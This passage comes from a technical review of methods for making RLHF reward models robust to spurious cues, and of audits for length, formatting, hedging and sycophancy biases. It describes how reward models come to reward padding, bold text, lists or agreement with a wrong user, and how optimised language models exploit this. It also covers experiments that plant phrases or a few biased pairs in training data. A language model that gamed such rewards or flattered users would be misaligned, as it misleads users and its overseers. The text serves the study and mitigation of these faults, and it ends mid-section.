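ICP needs a table of named features, but a reward model takes raw text as input and learns its own features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model to represent the text so that the same final predictor is optimal in every environment.

Suppose again that every pair has one response that opens with "Yes, you are right." That response is chosen in 80% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another. A model trained only on the opening would add about 1.4 points for it in the first dataset, but only about 0.4 in the second. No single weight is best for both datasets, so a model trained with IRM should ignore the opening.

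Solving this problem exactly is impractical. The usual approximation, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $\mathcal L_e$ in each environment:

$$\min_{h}\ \sum_e \mathcal L_e(h) + \lambda \sum_e s_e^2, \qquad s_e = \left.\frac{d\,\mathcal L_e(wh)}{dw}\right|_{w=1}$$

Here $h$ is the model's prediction, $w$ is a number that multiplies all of its predictions, and $s_e$ is the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ moves away from 1. The penalty is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. The developer sets the penalty's strength, $\lambda$.

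This checks only one way of improving the predictions, so some models that use an unstable cue can pass. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) constructed a case with two binary signals in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* One signal is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The other is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in another, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error losses; always predicting zero would score 0.5.

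| | Ordinary training | Exact IRM | IRM with the practical restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM uses only the stable signal and has the same loss in every environment. Under the practical restriction, the model relies more on the unstable signal than it would under ordinary training, and does worse when that signal reverses. Kamath and colleagues found the same problem with IRMv1. They calculated these losses from the exact distributions, so unlimited data would not solve the problem. Real samples add another difficulty, because even a link that is perfectly stable in the population will differ slightly between any two samples.

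*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one. A developer with five sources of preference data could easily face more than five unstable features.

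They also show that a non-linear predictor can almost satisfy the IRM objective and match the ideal predictor on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on data far enough from it. If the unstable links reverse there, its accuracy falls almost to zero. This result is more troubling for reward models, because optimising a language model against one tends to produce responses far from the training data.

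IRM can still work under favourable conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained simple text classifiers on the fixed outputs of DistilBERT. In nine experiments, they varied the strength of a misleading cue between two training environments and reversed the cue in the test data. IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training on the reversed data, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training set. When the two environments were identical, IRM reduced to ordinary training. Even a small difference between them helped, and larger differences tended to help more.

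They also tested a naturally occurring association between gender and profession in online biographies. They selected the training data so that the stereotype held for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other. When the association was reversed, accuracy averaged 79% for IRM and 43% for ordinary training. But Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no consistent benefit when they used existing categories, such as genres of text, as environments. Results improved when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias. A developer who does this must already know which cue to vary, and could instead train the reward model on edited pairs or penalise the cue directly.

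### Penalising a named cue

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues penalise a reward model if the distribution of its scores changes with a cue the developer has named. They aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that changing the cue in a response leaves its score unchanged. Testing this directly requires edited responses, which they consider hard to produce. Under their causal graph, however, a counterfactually invariant score must also be statistically independent of the cue, and developers can test for independence using ordinary data.

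They measure the dependence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb E_{y\sim Q}[f(y)]\right)^2$$

MMD averages each function $f$ in a family $\mathcal F$ over two groups of scores and takes the largest difference between the groups. For example, two groups with the same mean but different spreads differ in the average of their squared scores. With a suitable $\mathcal F$, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical.

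Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by a cue such as length. They then add a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the sum of the distances between all pairs of bins multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, but their causal argument supports only the unconditional version.

A reward model's scores can be independent of a cue even if the model uses it. For example, a model could add a point for length on half of the prompts and subtract a point on the other half, and its scores might still have the same distribution at every length.

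The penalty can also damage a model that has nothing wrong with it. In the earlier example of a reward model that rewards only correctness, long responses average 0.8 points more than short ones because more of them are correct. The scores therefore correlate with length, even though adding words would never change them. To make the averages equal, training would have to take 0.8 points off every long response or give less credit for correctness. Wang and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming in their causal graph that the cue and the quality of a response have no common cause. That assumption is doubtful for length, since the writer's knowledge can affect both length and quality.

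In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) present PRISM, a method that handles several named cues at once. One part of it penalises the squared correlation between the scores and each cue within every training batch. They note that preference datasets rarely include labels for such cues, so PRISM uses simple measurements such as length or a language model's judgement. When a cue accompanies real quality, removing the correlation has the same drawback as enforcing independence.

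### Separating causal from irrelevant factors

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, which doesn't require the developer to name a cue. It splits the language model's internal representation of a response into two parts, $z^c$ for the causes of preference and $z^{nc}$ for everything else. Only $z^c$ feeds into the score. Training then combines four goals:

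- $z^c$ should predict which response people chose.
- $z^c$ should hold as little other information as possible.
- The two parts together should allow a decoder to reconstruct the original representation.
- $z^{nc}$ should not predict people's choices.

For the last goal, CausalRM trains a second predictor to guess the choices from $z^{nc}$. Gradient reversal adjusts the representation to make this predictor worse.

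These goals do not distinguish a cause of preference from a cue that merely predicts it. If 80% of chosen responses open with a particular phrase, the phrase helps predict the choices, so training favors putting it in $z^c$ and removing it from $z^{nc}$. The limit on the information in $z^c$ may exclude a cue that adds little to the prediction, but it could also exclude a minor real quality. CausalRM makes no use of environments, which could have shown that a cue's link to preference was unstable.

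Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, state conditions under which such a separation is possible. They assume that a set of hidden factors generated each text, and that the developer can measure a surrogate for the cue, such as length. They treat the factors that are independent of the surrogate as unbiased. Their theorem requires that the surrogate takes at least two values, and that the probability of any event involving the biased factors changes when the surrogate changes. Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and surrogates recovers the unbiased factors, possibly in a transformed form that preserves all their information.

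The guarantee holds only with unlimited data and perfect training. In artificial data with known factors, the method, CARD (CAusal Reward Disentanglement), recovered the unbiased factors with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. The definition of an unbiased factor matters more in practice. If accurate answers tend to be longer, accuracy is not independent of length, so CARD would treat accuracy as biased and withhold it from the reward model.

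### Results for length and planted phrases

The studies of these three methods all tested a phrase that the researchers had planted in the training data. CausalRM's phrase was "Sure, here is the response:", and the others used "Yes, you are right." In each case, the phrase was more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

| Method | Measure | Standard reward model | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
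| MMD penalty, unconditional | Prompts for which all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% |
| MMD penalty, conditional | Same | 92.7% | 19.8% |
| CausalRM | Accuracy lost after planting, in percentage points | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| CARD | Lowest accuracy as the phrase became less reliable | 47% | 63% |

The MMD results come from language models that Wang and colleagues trained with each reward model, so they reflect behaviour after optimisation. The measure is lenient, because a language model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 responses to every prompt would score 0%. The users in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so agreeing with them was accurate. The experiment shows that the penalty can discourage a fixed phrase, but not whether the language model would correct a user who was wrong.

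CausalRM's advantage is large, but much of it may come from limiting the information in the representation. InfoRM, an earlier method that has this limit but doesn't split the representation, lost only 4.0 points. The planted phrase expresses no agreement with the user, although the paper presents the test as one of sycophancy. Resisting the phrase didn't guarantee good results elsewhere. In separate experiments on mathematics, a language model trained against InfoRM answered 48.0% of problems correctly, down from 66.9% before training, while one trained against CausalRM reached 74.0%.

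Ng and colleagues included prompts in which the user was wrong, which makes theirs the better test of sycophancy. They used small models, and CARD's accuracy was always within 5 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without the planted phrase. Its lowest accuracy, 63%, was therefore close to the best available in this set-up. In the same test, the MMD penalty reached 54% and random scores reached 49%. Ng and colleagues did not test length.

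Neither test on length used a planted bias. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on AlpacaFarm preference data and presented the results as plots. Both versions of the MMD penalty led to higher win rates against the starting model than a standard reward model with a length penalty. As they increased the weight of the MMD penalty, shorter responses moved up the ranking. This was the intended direction, but the same change would appear if the reward model had begun to penalise length.

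To test CausalRM, researchers grouped preferred answers to mathematical problems by length and averaged the model's scores in each group. The averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while those of other reward models varied much more and tended to fall as answers grew longer. But the groups contained answers to different problems, whose scores need not be comparable, and a long answer may belong to a harder problem. Lengthening and shortening answers to the same problem would give a clearer result.

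Wang and colleagues also tested other biases, and which version of their penalty worked better depended on the bias. On film reviews in which they had tied positive opinions to one topic, such as comedy, the conditional version reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy from about 74% to about 59%, while the unconditional version raised accuracy to 88%. The unconditional version also did better on demographic discrimination, a bias they had not planted. A developer therefore can't assume that whichever version best removed a bias tied to a phrase will suit another bias.

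### Biases that every annotator shares

Suppose that in the earlier example readers in both environments also liked length for its own sake, and preferred a long response 10 percentage points more often than a short one of the same quality. Quality alone would now fail the test, because readers would prefer 89% of good responses in A, where most of them are long, and 85% in B. Only quality and length together would pass, so ICP would return both. It would correctly identify the causes of these readers' choices, but the result would give a developer no reason to stop rewarding length.

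Ng and colleagues reach the same limit in a second theorem, which uses a variety of annotators instead of a named cue. Each annotator's ratings depend on some of the hidden factors, and under certain conditions the data are enough to identify the factors that all the annotators share. If one annotator responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and friendliness, the shared factors are accuracy and clarity. The shared factors are the unbiased ones only if no bias is common to all the annotators and every annotator responds to every real quality. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, an annotator who can't read code may not respond to whether it works, and correctness would then not be a shared factor. The experiments with CARD all used a named cue, so they did not test this theorem.

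More annotators of the same kind would not correct a bias that most people share, such as a preference for agreement. A developer needs some labels that do not depend on that bias. For factual questions, these could come from checking answers against a reference. For length, annotators could compare a response with a padded version of it, with instructions to choose the padded one only if the extra words add something useful.

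## Testing for length, formatting and style

Suppose an auditor rewrites several hundred responses and finds that adding a numbered list raises the score by 2 points. The reward model relies on lists, but readers of those responses may want lists. To call the reliance a fault, the auditor needs a standard of quality that does not come from the reward model. Published audits use human raters, a stronger language model or a written principle, and the choice of standard can change whether the reliance counts as a fault.

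### Choosing a standard

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge the same pairs of responses as the reward models. Human judgements come closest to what a reward model should predict, but they are misleading when people share the model's bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that length systematically confounds human judgements. Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge a technical answer, or disagree so much that the majority view is not very informative.

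A judge model costs far less than people, so Wang and colleagues could use one to screen hundreds of candidate biases. But the judge may have the same faults as the model under test, and an audit that relies on it could then miss them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed a particular kind of formatting from responses and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the versions with and without it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 86.75%, counting ties as half.

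A judge can be accurate on ordinary data and still have this problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images and tend to favour the more informative answer. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. An audit that isolates one feature contains many pairs in which that feature favours the wrong answer.

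A written principle is easy to apply consistently, but it can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat a win rate of about 50% as unbiased when two responses differ only in formatting, but that fails wherever formatting helps the reader, as numbering does in assembly instructions. Principles about correctness are safer because someone can check the answers, though this limits them to questions where checking is possible. For example, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) require that extra words alone not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

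The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more structured of two responses in 89.5% of pairs. This is a severe bias under the 50% principle, but human raters preferred the structured response about as often, so there is little to correct if human preferences are the standard. An auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results, and report the size of the effect separately from the judgment of whether it is a bias.

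### When length carries information

Length is one of the oldest concerns about reward models. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues showed that chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than rejected ones. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so this difference alone does not make length a spurious cue.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the response. They tested this division on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of 805 prompts, using GPT-4 to both write and judge the responses. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the longer version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Asking for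 broad, unrelated detail also lowered the win rate, as did asking for a concise answer. Asking for a comprehensive answer raised it.

This judge was therefore responding to more than word count. But the experiment doesn't show that readers wanted the extra information. In one published example, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer several hundred words long, while people chose a short one. The judge is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

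Removing all credit for length can be harmful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two corrections that weakened the correlation between reward and length. Both corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to separate length from correctness. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole response. In the graph, the text of a step determines its length and its correctness, and both affect the score. Other properties, such as fluency, may also affect it. Length and correctness can be correlated even though neither causes the other, because very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

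Let $P(c,\ell)$ be the score of a step with correctness $c$ and length $\ell$, and let asterisks mark reference values, such as an incorrect, short step. Leaving out the other properties, the difference between the two steps' scores splits into two parts:

$$P(c,\ell)-P(c^*,\ell^*) = \underbrace{P(c^*,\ell)-P(c^*,\ell^*)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{P(c,\ell)-P(c^*,\ell)}_{\text{correctness}}$$

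The length part compares two incorrect steps of different lengths, and the correctness part compares two steps of the same length. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Short step | Long step |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A long, correct step scores 0.6 more than a short, incorrect one. The formula attributes 0.1 of this to length and 0.5 to correctness. But lengthening a correct step adds 0.3, because in this model length raises the score more when the step is correct. An auditor should therefore measure the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect responses.

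To test real models, Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps either by repeating the text or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 reword it at greater length and leave any mistakes in place. A manual check of 300 reworded steps found that 95.3% kept their meaning. The paper's plots show that the longer versions tended to score higher. Repetition is the cleaner test because it can't add an explanation, but it makes a step clumsy, and a penalty for clumsiness could hide part of the reward for length.

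Their correction, CoLD, trains a small second model to estimate the part of the score that comes from length, then subtracts this estimate and a fixed penalty per token. They used the corrected scores to choose among 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems. With solutions from Llama-3-70B, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were 44% shorter. A length penalty alone made them 11% shorter and left accuracy at 44.8%. The test set included artificially lengthened copies of solutions, so some of the shortening may come from choosing the originals. The gain in accuracy is more informative, because it suggests that the uncorrected model sometimes scored a longer, incorrect solution above a correct one.

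### Five features compared with human judgement

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language research and 22 similar ones that they generated. They also generated the sycophancy queries, each of which expressed an opinion.

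GPT-4o answered each query and rewrote the answer twice, as in RATE, first to strengthen the feature and then to weaken it. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie, and the majority decided the human preference. The raters were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, except for vagueness, where three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions needed expertise. The researchers knew what the study was about, so their judgements were less independent.

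The study reports two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature:

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers that version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority, $h_i$:

$$\mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i-h_i|$$

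A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the longer version in half of the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

The researchers tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference collection, which combines several public datasets. The models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The disagreement rate was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

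These figures can be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. If a model with skew $s$ and people with skew $h$ chose independently, they would disagree on a share $s(1-h)+h(1-s)$ of pairs. For jargon, this gives 49%, so the models agreed with people no better than chance. For structure, it gives about 19%, so the low miscalibration mostly reflects a shared preference for structure and is weak evidence that the models could distinguish appropriate lists from inappropriate ones.

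Three proprietary language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the same pairs and also deviated from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness. An auditor who used one of them as the standard could have missed the reward models' faults on both.

The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature between the two responses with which response was chosen. Averaged over the features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The opposite signs matter more than the sizes, because they mean that people tended to choose slightly against features the model favored.

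The human standard was least reliable for length. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would all agree a quarter of the time, though the option of a tie makes unanimity rarer. Some of the models' apparent errors on length are therefore disagreements with a majority that could easily have gone the other way. With 100 pairs, a skew of 60% for any one model also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

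In the paper's example of added length, the rewrite adds a recommended duration and a mention of cortisol to a sentence about the benefits of exercise, so the test measures the effect of added information as well as padding. The published instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a misprint, since the models would be unlikely to have preferred the structured version so often if both versions were structured. Anyone repeating the study would need to write a new instruction.

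### From imbalanced data to a biased model

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. Annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one in the pair was structured, and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

Raters chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of the edited pairs. In ordinary data, technical language may accompany expertise, which would explain why annotators often chose it there. The edited pairs were meant to keep the content the same and change mainly the difficulty of the wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated. Under either explanation, a reward model could learn to score jargon higher from the choices of people who dislike it.

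Their analysis can't establish that the imbalance caused the bias, because they didn't change the data and retrain the models. Zhang and colleagues ran that kind of experiment for bold text and lists. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed every example that contained the formatting under test, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained others after adding a few pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected one was the same response without it. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

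| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

UltraFeedback supplied at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. That was enough to create a strong preference for bold text, and about 100 pairs were enough for lists. Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, this is much better evidence that the data caused the preferences than a correlation between the two would be.

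However, the same number of bold responses in natural data would probably have a weaker effect. The two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label, and no other examples showed a formatted response losing. The first row also shows that removing every example of bold text did not make the model quite neutral. Some of the preference may come from the language model the researchers built it on.

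### Formatting on different kinds of prompt

Formatting is easier to audit than most features because a program can measure much of it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. A program can also delete the asterisks without changing any words, which avoids the side effects of using a rewriter. Lists are harder to remove because turning one into prose usually requires adding connecting words.

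In their tests of existing models, Zhang and colleagues removed formatting from responses that already had it, so their results describe its effect in responses where a language model had used it. FsfairX, a reward model that Reber and colleagues also tested, preferred the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs, the one with a list in 68.5%, and the one with emojis in only 15%. NCSOFT's corrected version of FsfairX preferred bold text less often, at 77.5%, but lists more often, at 84%. An auditor who had checked only the biases that NCSOFT targeted would have missed the increased preference for lists.

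Win rates do not show how large an effect is. Wang and colleagues measured the change in score for Skywork-V2-8B, using 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 requests for how-to guides. The table gives the average change when the feature is present, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Broad mixture | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| List | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
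| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative opening | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

The average of 0.02 for lists on the broad mixture could combine prompts where lists help with others where they hurt.

The +2.30 effect on how-to guides may not be a fault. Step-by-step instructions suit a list, and human raters might well prefer one too. The effect would be harder to defend if it were equally large for how-to questions with one-sentence answers. To find out, an auditor could split the how-to prompts by whether the answer has several steps, then ask people to compare the versions with and without lists in each group.

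### Tests with known answers

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions with known answers, so that the results wouldn't depend on taste. The models were Skywork-V2-8B, two others from the same family that are smaller or built on a different base model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct solution of similar length (171) and a longer version of the correct solution (477). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

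| Reward model | Correct solution, original length | Correct solution, lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% comes from a preference for long answers. The newer models penalize long answers. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The size of this penalty is less certain, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the longer solutions and may have introduced mistakes that would justify part of the lower score.

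Ordinary data would have suggested that the newer models favour added length. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, length correlated positively with score for all four of them, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Longer responses there may be better, or may answer prompts that receive higher scores. The same model can therefore give higher scores to long responses on average and still penalise added length in mathematics.

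Fein and colleagues tested overconfidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. They require scores to follow this order, from highest to lowest: a plain correct answer, a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The reasoning becomes clear from the viewpoint of a language model in training. Suppose hedging costs $a$ points when an answer is right and earns $b$ points when it is wrong. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by hedging if

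$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, it should hedge when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If hedging loses points in both cases, it should never hedge, however unsure it is.

Most of the reward models penalised hedging in both cases. Skywork-V2-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% to 10% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The AllenAI model was an exception on one benchmark, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, it often scored lower than a confident wrong one, and the share of comparisons it won fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

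Another test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between a model's favoured confidence level and its success was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, the best of the five, and almost zero for DeBERTa.

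The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not matter. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for Skywork-V2-8B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 15.0 and 0.8. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence instead, Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy differed between the first and last positions by 24.3 points on mathematics but only 1.8 on MMLU. A model can therefore look almost free of this bias in one subject or layout and show it clearly in another.

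### Recognising which model wrote a response

Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and a reward model may learn to favour some of them. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated the length-adjusted probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means that the text is more typical of that model than of the others. Across 4,800 responses, the average absolute correlation between this measure and the reward model's score was only about 0.1, but each reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

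This is weaker evidence than their edited pairs, because a response typical of a capable model may also be better. The calculation also pools responses to 2,400 prompts, but scores are comparable only within a prompt, so differences between prompts could create or hide a correlation.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, approach the question through training. They trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in the training set 20 times and out of it five times. For each pair, they calculated

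$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\left[p \mid \text{pair in training}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p \mid \text{pair held out}\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. A pair that it predicts with 90% probability after training on it, but only 40% otherwise, has a memorisation score of 0.5. The model had to learn that pair individually, because what it learned from other pairs pointed the wrong way.

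They then looked for features that predict these scores. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, they identified the model that wrote each response as the strongest determinant. The reward models favoured the language models that people also tended to prefer. This made their predictions more accurate when people chose the response from the generally preferred model, but predictions on held-out pairs were much worse when people chose the other response. After training on such pairs, the reward models did better on them, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions.

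Length followed a similar pattern. The reward models predicted human choices well on new pairs when people had preferred the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise many of the pairs in which people had preferred the other one. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most heavily memorised pairs was often very short, sometimes a single word.

The reward model receives only the text, so the influence of model identity doesn't depend on a label naming the model. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, which don't establish which aspects of a model's writing matter. Each pair was also held out only five times, so its individual score is imprecise. To go further, an auditor could have one language model reword another's answers without changing their content, and have a third reword the same answers as a control. If the reward depends on the rewriter's style,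 the auditor can test that model's writing habits one at a time.

Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend testing reward models on responses from language models that did not contribute to the training data. Ordinary test pairs come from the same language models as the training pairs, so a reward model can score well by recognising which language model produced a response instead of assessing the response's quality.

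## Testing for sycophancy

Unlike length, agreement depends on the prompt, because a response can agree with a user only if the user has expressed a view. A response claiming that unused muscle turns into fat is an ordinary mistake if the question was neutral, but may be sycophantic if the user has just suggested it. Agreement is the right response when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An auditor has to know whether the users were right before calling a reward model's preference for agreement a fault.

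### What to change

An auditor can change the user's stated view, the response's stance or its tone, and each change measures something different.

The test closest to the usual meaning of sycophancy changes the user's view and keeps the response fixed. *SWAY* (2026), which measures sycophancy in language models, points out that the definition is causal, because it implies that the model would have answered differently if the user had taken another view. A reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt, so a response that scores 3 under one prompt and 2 under another is not necessarily worse under the second. The auditor should therefore score two fixed responses under both prompts and see whether the gap between their scores changes.

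Changing the response from agreement to correction under a single prompt avoids this problem, but it usually also changes whether the response is correct.

Changing the tone means adding or removing praise and validation without changing the content. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement (whether a model adopts the user's position) from praise (how positively it evaluates the position, the work or the person), since a response can correct a user warmly or agree curtly. In tests of invariant reward models, researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of responses, which changes the tone but not necessarily the stance.

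### Crossing the user's view with the response

A simple design separates agreement from correctness. Take questions with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. For each question, write one prompt in which the user suggests the correct answer and another in which the user suggests the wrong one. Then write two responses that differ only in which answer they give, and score both under each prompt. Suppose the average scores are:

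| | Response agrees | Response disagrees | Agreeing minus disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 5.0 (correct answer) | 1.0 (wrong answer) | +4.0 |
| User is wrong | 2.5 (wrong answer) | 3.5 (correct answer) | −1.0 |

Only comparisons within a row are safe, because the two rows have different prompts. If agreement adds $a$ points and correctness adds $c$, then

$$a + c = 4.0, \qquad a - c = -1.0$$

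which gives $a = 1.5$ and $c = 2.5$. When the user is wrong, this reward model still prefers the correction by 1 point on average, so a test that looked only at the average winner would pass it. Without the credit for agreement, the correction would lead by 2.5 points. The smaller lead matters because scores vary between questions, and the wrong answer will win more of them.

A reward model that ignored agreement would have gaps of equal size and opposite sign, such as +2.5 and −2.5. Two positive gaps would mean that agreement outweighs correctness. Gaps of +2 and −3 would mean that the model subtracts half a point for agreement, which is the opposite fault to sycophancy.

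The calculation assumes that agreement raises the reward by the same amount whether the user is right or wrong. This can be tested with a third prompt in which the user states no view. If the correct answer leads by 3.2 points under this neutral prompt, a correct suggestion adds 0.8 to its lead and a wrong suggestion removes 2.2. The average is still 1.5, but most of the effect comes from the harmful case, where the user is wrong.

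Some deference may also be reasonable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models were more likely to adopt a suggested answer when the prompt described its source as more accurate. It suggests that models use information from the context in general, and that factual sycophancy is probably a failure of this behaviour in which they give the user's position too much weight. Suppose a reward model gives the correct one of two answers a 60% chance of being right, and the user, judging independently, is right 80% of the time. If the user suggests the wrong answer, the correct answer's chance falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%, so it is sensible to prefer the user's answer. If the reward model had started at 95%, the chance would fall only to 83%, and the correct answer would still be preferable. A test should therefore use questions that the reward model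 can answer confidently by itself.

### Results for five reward models

Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no view. They then added "I think the answer is" and an option to the prompt, and scored short responses that stated an answer. The first two columns of figures show how often a wrong suggestion stopped the correct answer from scoring highest, overall and across four sets of questions. The third shows how often the correct answer still scored highest after a correct suggestion. The last comes from a separate analysis of questions that the reward model had initially got wrong, and shows how often a correct suggestion fixed the mistake.

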